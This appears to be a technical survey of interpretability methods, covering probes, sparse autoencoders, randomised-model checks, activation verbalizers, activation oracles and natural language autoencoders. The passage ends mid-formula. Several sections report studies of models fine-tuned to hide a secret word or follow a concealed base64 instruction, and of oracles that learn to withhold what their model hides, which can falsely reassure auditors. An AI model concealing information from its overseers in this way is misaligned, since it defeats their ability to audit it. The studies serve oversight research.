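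To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these assignments, so a probe that gets them right must have learned them itself. They call this a *control task* and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

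| Probe | Source of activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

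The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The untrained network in the last row used random weights to mix ELMo's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words before a network takes their context into account. The probe on ELMo's trained second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the probe on this untrained network, but its higher selectivity suggests that it relied less on recognising the word and more on something ELMo had learned from context.

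Not everyone accepts selectivity as a way to choose probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions penalising probes for memorising, and argues that a more complex probe is less likely to misjudge what a network has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The control task relies on the activations not containing the answers, but a probe can look up a word's random tag from any activation that clearly identifies the word. A low selectivity score can therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe, though it is still a useful warning that high accuracy alone proves little.

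### Properties that the model does not need

Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing the tense would score 50%, but a probe for it scored 82.8% on one of the past-tense networks and 82.9% on its ordinary counterpart. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular gave similarly small differences.

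Much of this information came from embeddings that other researchers had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a network of the same design starting from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The accuracy was again about the same whether or not the network's task could involve tense.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" from the activations with accuracy well above chance, though the accuracy was lower in smaller networks.

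A successful probe shows only that a property can be recovered from the activations. Researchers have to change the activations and observe the output to find out whether the model uses the property. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, since a model is unlikely to rely on something that a capable probe cannot find.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

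Probes can look only for properties that someone has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for candidates without labels. It rests on the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder tries to rebuild an activation *h* from a few such directions:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ.

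Each *d*ⱼ is a learned direction, and each *z*ⱼ is a strength that the autoencoder computes from *h*. Most strengths are zero. Training typically minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength. Researchers call a direction together with its strength a *feature*, although in feature attribution the word means a part of the input.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. People cannot label that many by hand, so researchers use other language models. Korznikov and colleagues followed a common procedure:

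1. Run the explained model on a large body of text and collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, what the passages have in common. Its answer, such as "math expressions", becomes the feature's label.
3. Collect 50 new passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not.
4. Give a separate copy of the language model the label and these passages, and ask which ones activate the feature. The label's score is the share it gets right.

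Step 4 is a form of *detection*. In *fuzzing*, the scoring model receives passages with certain tokens (words or fragments of words) marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label. The prompt published in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) contains only the label and the marked text. In *simulation*, the scoring model estimates the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and real strengths.

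The explained model contributes only the choice of passages and the feature's activation strength at each token. The language model that writes the label infers the common pattern from the text, using its own knowledge of language, and the scoring model finds the same pattern in other text. A high score shows that someone can predict from the text when the feature will be active, which could be true even if the explained model only passed on which word it had received.

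The same applies to images. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o pictures in which the patches that activated a neuron were more visible than the rest. GPT-4o labeled one neuron "concept related to lamps". A separate program that finds objects from descriptions then marked the lamps in an image, and the label's score was the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations. The program had no access to the explained model, so the score depends on how well the neuron's activity matches what is visible in the picture.

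### Randomising the explained model

One way to test whether an explanation depends on what a model learned is to randomize the model's weights and explain it again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized an image classifier's weights layer by layer, from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after.

The plain gradient measures how far a small change in each pixel would move the class score. Its maps changed substantially, as did those of Grad-CAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any trained model. Integrated gradients and a simpler method both multiply the gradient by the pixel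 values, which carries outlines from the picture into their maps. A bird's outline therefore remained visible after much of the network was random, even though the positive and negative signs were scrambled.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

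The result of such a test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one. If a picture has only one prominent object, a good explanation and an edge detector will both outline it. Similar maps for the trained and random networks therefore prove that the map of that picture is no evidence of what the model learned, but not that the method always ignores the model.

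### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on up to five variants of each of five Pythia language models, which have 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights.

| Variant | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
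| Fully randomised | Random, but fixed for each token | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the control, the word "record" has a different embedding at each occurrence, so the model cannot identify the word from its embedding. For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features, had a 70-billion-weight Llama model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

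The trained and randomised models had similar scores, and the control scored at about chance. Heap and colleagues present the overall results as curves, but they also publish randomly chosen example features from the largest model. Over the ten examples from layers 0 to 16, the average score is 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the randomised model that kept its embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Ten features are too few for a precise comparison, but they show the same pattern. The result held across model sizes. For models of up to 1 billion weights, it also held when Heap and colleagues scored the labels by detection. A very small autoencoder got similar label scores too, even though it reconstructed the activations of the 1-billion-weight model much less well.

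Some of the labels for random networks are accurate. One feature responded almost exclusively to the token "record", and its label, which described the uses of that word, scored 0.969. In other labels, the labelling model added meaning. A feature in layer 12 of a randomised network responded to the token "hand", and its label begins "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand". The label scored 0.917, although three of the five passages printed with it use "hand" in the phrase "on the other hand". Another feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A network with random weights could not have grouped these words by meaning, so the idea of authority must have come from the labelling model.

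### Why random networks have readable features

Heap and colleagues offer an explanation for the high scores. Suppose that an input is already a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros and the columns of *D* are the directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The directions have changed but *z* has not, so the result is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. An autoencoder can be trained to find the new directions the same way it would have been trained to find the old ones. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in small experiments the structure was still visible after them. A random network sometimes even made its inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving old structure or creating new sparsity matters more in transformers.

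The control fits this account. A fully randomised network gives "record" a meaningless embedding, but the embedding is the same every time, so a feature can still detect "record". When the embedding changes at every occurrence, the labels fail, even though all the other weights are trained.

A label can therefore describe an activation accurately without describing any computation the network learned. The "record" feature does track the word "record" in the random network's activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept of records. Someone could use the label to find out what information reaches layer 16, but not what training taught the model.

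Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect interesting learned computation. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They note that they tested one family of models on one dataset, with one labelling model.

They did find a difference that did not show up in the averages. They measured the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is near zero if all the activation comes from a single token and higher if it is spread over many. The entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that both responded to many different tokens and had labels that predicted their activation well. These features are better candidates for something the model learned.

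Entropy alone does not identify them, because it was highest in the control, whose features had no describable pattern. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that recur when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start with features that do not. Both groups include features with low and high entropy. But the recurring ones range from single words to higher-level concepts expressed in many ways, while the others respond to patterns such as punctuation, formatting and short fragments of words. A feature whose label predicts it well is harder to dismiss if it also has high entropy and recurs in a retrained autoencoder.

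Features with ambitious names often fail the first of these conditions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) calculates how much of a feature's activation comes from its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, those tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features. A feature that mostly responds to words such as "therefore" could easily get the label "logical reasoning", and the label would predict the feature's activation well on text where people reason.

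### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the explainer without changing the explained model. In one version, the autoencoder's directions *d*ⱼ stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to those values. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stayed random.

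The autoencoder with partly restricted directions had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained one. It also came close on reconstruction and on a test of editing the model's answers. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they stress that they are criticizing the measures and not autoencoders in general.

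The restricted directions were less random than the description suggests. The rule allows a direction made of 0.8 times its random starting point and 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the perpendicular direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the rule still allows a lot of learning. The strictly frozen versions did worse. With random activation patterns, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7, and reconstruction fell from 0.85 to about 0.6 in one type of autoencoder.

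Two further results support the conclusion more directly. The first comes from a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the directions that make up the activations.

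The second is a probing test, in which researchers use labelled examples to pick the one feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and then train a probe on it. At one setting, an autoencoder with frozen random directions scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, and researchers can use the labels to find them. The test therefore relies on outside information to find the concept, which the autoencoder was supposed to do.

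### How far to trust a score

Label scores also depend on choices unrelated to the explained model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the labelling model and the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, on all four measures and both language models tested.

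They express reliability as the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect. When they only reworded the labels, reliability on the two models was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection scores, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing scores. Fuzzing was the main measure in the random-transformer experiment. Its low reliability does not overturn that result, because average scores were fairly stable and detection showed the same similarity. But it makes any single feature's score, such as the 0.917 for "hand", a poor guide to that feature. On three of the four measures, including detection, the ten best-scoring features from one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

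Randomised models can at least provide a standard for judging a score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test. Researchers apply the same explainer to *B* randomised versions of the model and count how many, *k*, score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If 12 of 99 random networks match the real model's score, *p* is 13/100, or 0.13, which is weak evidence that the explanation depends on anything learned. The smallest possible *p* with 99 networks is 0.01.

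The result depends on which kind of random model researchers choose as the control. Nearly any feature that detects a word would beat a control in which a word's embedding changes at every occurrence, because that control removes the words' identities. The same feature might not beat a randomised network with fixed embeddings. Claims about what training added should use the fixed-embedding control and compare features that respond to similar numbers of tokens. Otherwise, easy single-word features will dominate the average and hide the results for abstract ones.

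## Language models that answer questions about activations

A *verbalizer* is a language model that describes in words the activations another model computed on a single input, whereas a feature's label summarises what many passages have in common. Users can ask the verbalizer questions about the explained model, such as what persona that model has adopted or what information it has about a person. A correct answer may come from what the explained model computed, but the verbalizer may also have reconstructed the input text and answered from that, or used facts from its own training.

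### Patchscopes and SelfIE

The first two methods, both from early 2024, need no training. In the method of Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, the explained model processes a *source prompt*, and researchers copy the activation *h* from one position and layer. They then run a second model, often a copy of the first, on a *target prompt* that contains a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's activation *h̄* with the copied one:

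*h̄* ← *f*(*h*).

The function *f* can leave the activation unchanged or convert it for a model with a different internal format. The target prompt determines the question being asked. For example, inserting a country's activation at X in "The capital of X is" tests whether the second model can produce the capital from that activation.

In one experiment, a second model described the explained model's activations for the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The descriptions referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and only later to Alexander. The second model had the same knowledge each time, so the change must have come from the activations.

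Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information. The activation of "France" may contain only the country's identity, and the second model may supply "Paris". The added computation can be considerable. On questions that required combining two facts, a Patchscope was right 50% of the time, while the model was right less than 20% of the time when asked normally. This can help correct a model's errors, but it also means a Patchscope can give an answer that the explained model did not reach.

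Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, insert an activation into a prompt that asks the same model to repeat or summarise a message. The model tends to keep writing after it has described the activation. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained the whole statement or just the mountain's name. To find out, they score each word by

*P*(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − *P*(word | prompt, earlier words).

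After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" is likely with or without the activation, so it scores near zero. The score is less useful when the prompt is a direct question. If the question is which country the mountain is in, "Nepal" will score highly because the verbalizer can't identify the mountain without the activation, but the link from Everest to Nepal could still come entirely from the verbalizer.

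### Training a verbalizer with LatentQA

A verbalizer without training often works poorly, because activations from the middle of a network differ from those it normally has where they are inserted. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained one, as follows:

1. Put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary message such as "What color is the sky?"
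2. Run the explained model on both and record its activations at layer 15.
3. Have another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, write questions and answers about the instruction's effects. For "How will the assistant speak?", the answer is "Like a pirate".
4. Insert the activations at the input layer of a copy of the explained model, add the question, and train the copy to give the answer.

The dataset has 16,732 examples, covering personas, goals and facts stated in the prompt. Early verbalizers often failed on new material, partly because they could read the instruction's words directly from the activations at those words. In part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only the activations from the message that followed, which still carry traces of the instruction. This makes copying harder, but the right answer is still a fact about text that the explained model received.

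In one test, a hidden instruction told the explained model to pretend to be a famous person. The verbalizer received activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the messages and the replies. On a list of 25 scientists, the verbalizer's accuracy in identifying the person was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. The activations therefore contained information that was hard to infer from the visible conversation. But this information came from the explained model's input, since the hidden instruction included the name, and was not necessarily a result of the model's computation.

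A second test measured how well each method could recover facts about a subject mentioned in the text, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Across six kinds of question, the trained verbalizer averaged 70%, linear probes 38% and Patchscopes 32%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer may hallucinate, but argue that it could not have done so well on such tests if it did.

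### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested that argument. They repeated the six kinds of question with two models of about 8 billion weights, Llama3 and Ministral, and added a text-only baseline in which the same language model received the original text and the question, but no activations.

| Method | What it receives | Llama3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
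| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

For Llama3, the trained verbalizer scored 7 or 8 points higher than the baseline on the two kinds of question about athletes and 13 points lower on questions about which country a food comes from. The scoring favoured Patchscopes, which got one attempt per layer of the verbalizer and was marked correct if any attempt contained the answer. With a single attempt, its average score fell to about 0.1.

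The verbalizers still needed the activations to find out which country or athlete a question was about. But a verbalizer could answer "yen" either by reporting a fact that the explained model retrieved or by recovering the word "Japan" from the activations and supplying "yen" itself, and the test cannot distinguish these two cases.

The second of these routes begins with *text inversion*, in which a verbalizer recovers the input text and answers from it. To test whether this could be enough, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama3, which averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer. On each kind of question, it scored within a point of its result with the original text, so the reconstruction had lost almost nothing needed for the answers.

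A single token's activation preserved less information. The best combination of reconstruction and question answering averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes with all its attempts and 0.1 for Patchscopes with a single attempt.

These experiments show that text inversion is sufficient for much of the verbalizers' success, but they don't show that the verbalizers work that way. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) presents a system that explicitly uses text inversion. One model reconstructs text from an activation without seeing the question, and a second model answers from the reconstruction alone. Users can read the text behind an answer, but they still can't tell how much the second model added from its own knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists implicit reconstruction of the input among LatentQA's limitations.

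### PersonaQA and facts that only one model has

When the verbalizer is a copy of the explained model, both models have learned that Japan uses the yen, so a correct answer could come from either one. Li and colleagues therefore created PersonaQA, a set of fictional people with six attributes each, such as country of origin, favourite food and favourite board game. They fine-tuned the explained model on made-up biographies and interviews but did not show these to the verbalizer. The dataset's three versions differ in how easily someone could guess the attributes from a name.

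| Version | Attributes | Text-only baseline, country | Trained verbalizer, country | Trained verbalizer, average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Typical for the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | The same attributes, reassigned at random | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | Invented, as are the names | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the original version, a verbalizer that recovers a Portuguese-sounding name can guess Portugal or Brazil from the name alone. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.03 once the name no longer suggested the country, so the higher score was not good evidence that it had extracted the explained model's knowledge. Its answers for the shuffled people matched the original attributes better than the ones the explained model had learned, because they came from the verbalizer's own associations with the names.

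The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The explained model had learned the invented attributes, but the verbalizer had never encountered them, so the verbalizer might have failed even if it could read the activations. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on invented biographies as well, using 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute. Its scores rose well above zero. In a reverse test, they kept this verbalizer but replaced the explained model with the ordinary Llama3, which had no information about these people. A verbalizer that reported only information the explained model had should have scored zero.

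| Average over six attributes | Both models trained on the facts | Only the verbalizer trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Trained verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The scores were no lower when the explained model lacked the facts. The activation supplied the person's name, and the verbalizer supplied the other values, which it knew only from its own training. Some of the correct answers were probably also lucky guesses, since there were so few values to choose from.

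A linear probe trained on the explained model's activations also averaged only 0.25 on people outside its training set. The activations may therefore have contained little information about the attributes, which would limit even a perfect verbalizer. But that cannot explain the results of the reverse test, where the explained model did not contain the right answers.

A verbalizer from a different model family would share less knowledge with the explained model, but it would have to interpret activations unlike its own. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama3's activations, it averaged only 0.08 on the original six kinds of question. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses one verbalizer for several model families, reports better results for the general topic of a text. The mismatch between models did the most harm to answers about specific facts, which are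 needed to test the explained model's knowledge.

Most verbalizers therefore still start as copies of the explained model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies verbalizers trained to describe activations so that the activations can be recovered from the descriptions. It acknowledges that its verbalizer has the same prior knowledge as the model it describes, and that its experiments do not separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the model's.

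### Activation oracles and hidden knowledge

*Activation oracles* are verbalizers trained on a wider range of tasks in the hope that they will answer almost any question about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million training examples, some 60 times as many as LatentQA has. They combined three tasks:

- answering LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions;
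- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives.

The third task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from ordinary text. It also rewards the oracle for recovering text near the activation.

The training uses activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the explained model. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation *v*, and a question. Early in the oracle's own processing, *v* is added to the placeholder's activation *h* after being scaled to the same length:

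*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. In *Taboo*, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle was trained only on the original model, and the prompts did not contain the secret word, so it could not have gotten the word from its training or from the input text. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

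In another, less conclusive test, a model received an instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and followed it without revealing it. The oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. But the instruction was in the prompt, so an oracle that recovered the encoded text could in principle have decoded it. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study, notes that this was also the only task on which another method outperformed the oracle, because suitable prompts could get the model to reveal its instruction.

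A third test gave the oracle the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original on the same prompt. Subtracting removes much of what the prompt contributes, which makes text inversion less useful. The oracle could still identify, for example, that a model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice from a prompt that had nothing to do with money. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, where a 2 meant identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. A specialised method that required tuning for each task scored about the same.

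Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of PersonaQA with 100 people and shuffled attributes. The explained model received only "My name is" and a person's name. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all three training tasks. Often only three to five people shared an attribute, so a blind guess would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training tasks had no detectable effect on its result.

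These results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to. Favourite foods such as pizza are ordinary words, so the results should be compared with the shuffled version, where the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 4%, rather than with the fantasy version, where the scores were zero. The difference between 4% and 14% could come from the broader training, but the two experiments also used different models and fictional people. The insertion point for the activations also matters, since moving it from the input layer to the next one improved the result on the base64 task by 11 points.

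The type of secret probably matters more. A Taboo model was fine-tuned to describe a single word without saying it, so the word may influence its activations on almost any prompt. A PersonaQA model that reads "My name is Maria Silva" has little need to retrieve her favourite board game. The PersonaQA models answered more than 80% of direct questions about the people correctly but scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so they may not have represented the facts firmly. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA alone did about as well on the three secret-keeping tasks as the best earlier interpretability methods, which also suggests that the test accounts for part of the difference.

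The clearest way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with a related kind of verbalizer and three Taboo models made from the same original model. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each model even though all three processed identical text, so the difference must have come from the models' weights.

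An oracle's answer can be based on the explained model's activations and still state a conclusion that the model never reached. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several clues about a user but has not combined them to predict that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where people come from might combine the clues itself and correctly answer that the user is Irish.

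### The text-inversion critique

In early 2026, researchers tried the published oracles on safety-related tasks and found them hard to use. Many answers were vague or wrong, and many of the correct ones could have come from nearby text, which the oracles had been trained to predict.

One of their tests used pairs of maths problems. One version gave the explained model all the information it needed, and the other left out a measurement. The researchers found phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations from those phrases, so the words were the same even though the problems differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

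In another test, the researchers asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. About 5% (roughly 100 of 2,300) remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone.

The verbalizer's own knowledge made the results hard to interpret when the researchers looked for censored information. Qwen3, a Chinese model, has information about events such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square but often refuses to discuss them. An oracle made from Qwen3 could describe the withheld information, but it sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. Training it to answer questions had apparently weakened its censorship, so its answers were not evidence that it had found the information in the activations.

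The oracles did better in a test where researchers pushed a model's activations towards talking like a pirate. When the push was weak, the text hardly changed and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change in the activations. Text inversion can't easily explain this result, which suggests that oracles can read some differences in activations even if they miss others.

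### Attempts to improve the oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) made four changes to the training method. The most important was to replace LatentQA's questions with ones written by a language model, which split the explained model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the explained model's activations on that text. The other changes were to train on text that the explained model had written itself, to use activations from five neighbouring layers, and to give the inserted activations more weight.

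They also created AObench, a set of tests meant to be hard to pass by text inversion. In one test, the oracle receives activations from identical words in different contexts and should give different answers. They adjust the overall score so that guessing gives zero.

| Training method | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original oracle | 0.244 |
| With the model's own text only | 0.274 |
| With the new questions only | 0.310 |
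| With all four changes | 0.435 |

Bauer and colleagues describe the capability gains as marginal and the usability gains as substantial. The improved oracles followed instructions better and gave less generic answers. A score for avoiding false or unsupported claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6% after an initial setback. They attribute the setback to the new questions, which made the oracle's claims more specific and so easier to fault. An oracle trained on a narrow task could match a linear probe for that task but never clearly beat it.

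They also defend the original oracles against part of the critique. One task was to detect whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. The oracles made from Qwen3 tended to answer "no" to everything, so their accuracy was at chance (50%), but they gave "yes" a higher probability when it was correct. The original oracle's AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.83. The tendency to answer "no" cannot explain all of the earlier poor results, because the critics had already used AUC and got only 0.60, with a larger Qwen3 model and a somewhat different test.

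The number of activations also matters. When asked why Qwen3 was about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than an ordinary Qwen3's score with the full text. The oracle may have used information beyond the text, but 50 activations also make text inversion easier, and the oracle, unlike the ordinary model, had been trained to answer questions of this general kind.

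A fairer comparison would be to train a second model on the same questions and give it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues did this once, early in their project, and the two models performed similarly. They mention the result only in a footnote and do not consider it strong evidence. The result would not be surprising if it held up, because a copy of the explained model can compute the same activations from the text. In that case, oracles would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains certain information, or for examining a model whose weights have been changed, but not for monitoring a model whose full text is available.

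### Consistent errors

A simple way to reduce hallucinations is to ask the oracle the same question several times. On a version of Taboo, Bauer and colleagues found that a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but about four fifths of the items were left without an accepted answer.

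Checking for agreement between repeated answers filters out unstable guesses, but not an error that the oracle makes every time. In the earlier critique, an oracle asked to predict the results of arithmetic problems kept answering 10 or 12, whether the true result was 138 or −8,369, so repeating the question would not have exposed the error.

An oracle can also learn consistent errors from the model it is meant to examine. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on Taboo models that were already hiding a word. For all five words tested, these oracles became worse at reporting the word their own model had hidden, though they could still report others. A probe could find the word in the oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. The oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers. An auditor who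 trained an oracle on a suspect model could therefore be falsely reassured because the oracle had learned to withhold the same information.

### Solutions that the model never found

Oracles can write out whole chains of reasoning, which would be valuable when a model answers immediately, with no written reasoning to check. Researchers tested this on about 900 school maths competition problems. They required Qwen3 to answer at once and asked its oracle what the model was computing.

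When the oracle received activations from the text of the problem, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong. If *A* stands for "the oracle writes a correct solution", then

*P*(*A* | the model was right) ≈ *P*(*A* | the model was wrong),

so seeing such a solution says almost nothing about whether the model found it. The likeliest explanation is that the oracle recovered the problem from the activations and solved it. It was also in a better position to do so, because it could write out the steps while Qwen3 had to answer immediately.

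The researchers then gave the oracle activations from meaningless filler that Qwen3 produced before its answer, instead of those from the problem text. The oracle still wrote fluent solutions, but sometimes to a different problem. In one case, Qwen3 had to divide 128 students into teams of at most eight and correctly answered 16. The oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and got four groups. The language models that graded the solutions gave this one the highest mark for coherence, which suggests they were judging whether the reasoning made sense, not whether it led to Qwen3's answer.

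Even when the oracle's solution reaches the right answer, it may not show how the model got there. Another problem was to count the ways police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Qwen3 correctly answered 105. The oracle described sorting eight people into four couples and gave a valid formula, 8! / (2⁴ × 4!) = 105. But Qwen3 could also have multiplied 7 × 5 × 3 or remembered the answer from its training data, and the oracle's solution would have looked just as convincing.

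## Descriptions trained to reconstruct an activation

Activation oracles learn to give answers that researchers took from the text, so their training never checks an answer against the activation. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) adds this check by having one language model describe an activation in English and another try to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained information about the activation, though what it says may still be false.

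Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic, where most of them work, uses it to audit its Claude models before release.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the explained model:

1. The *verbalizer* AV receives an activation *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description *z*, usually four or five short passages.
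2. The *reconstructor* AR receives only *z* and estimates *h*. It consists of the explained model's layers up to the one that *h* came from, followed by a learned linear map.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the estimate, with all activations scaled to length 1:

*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².

Researchers usually report the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

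FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

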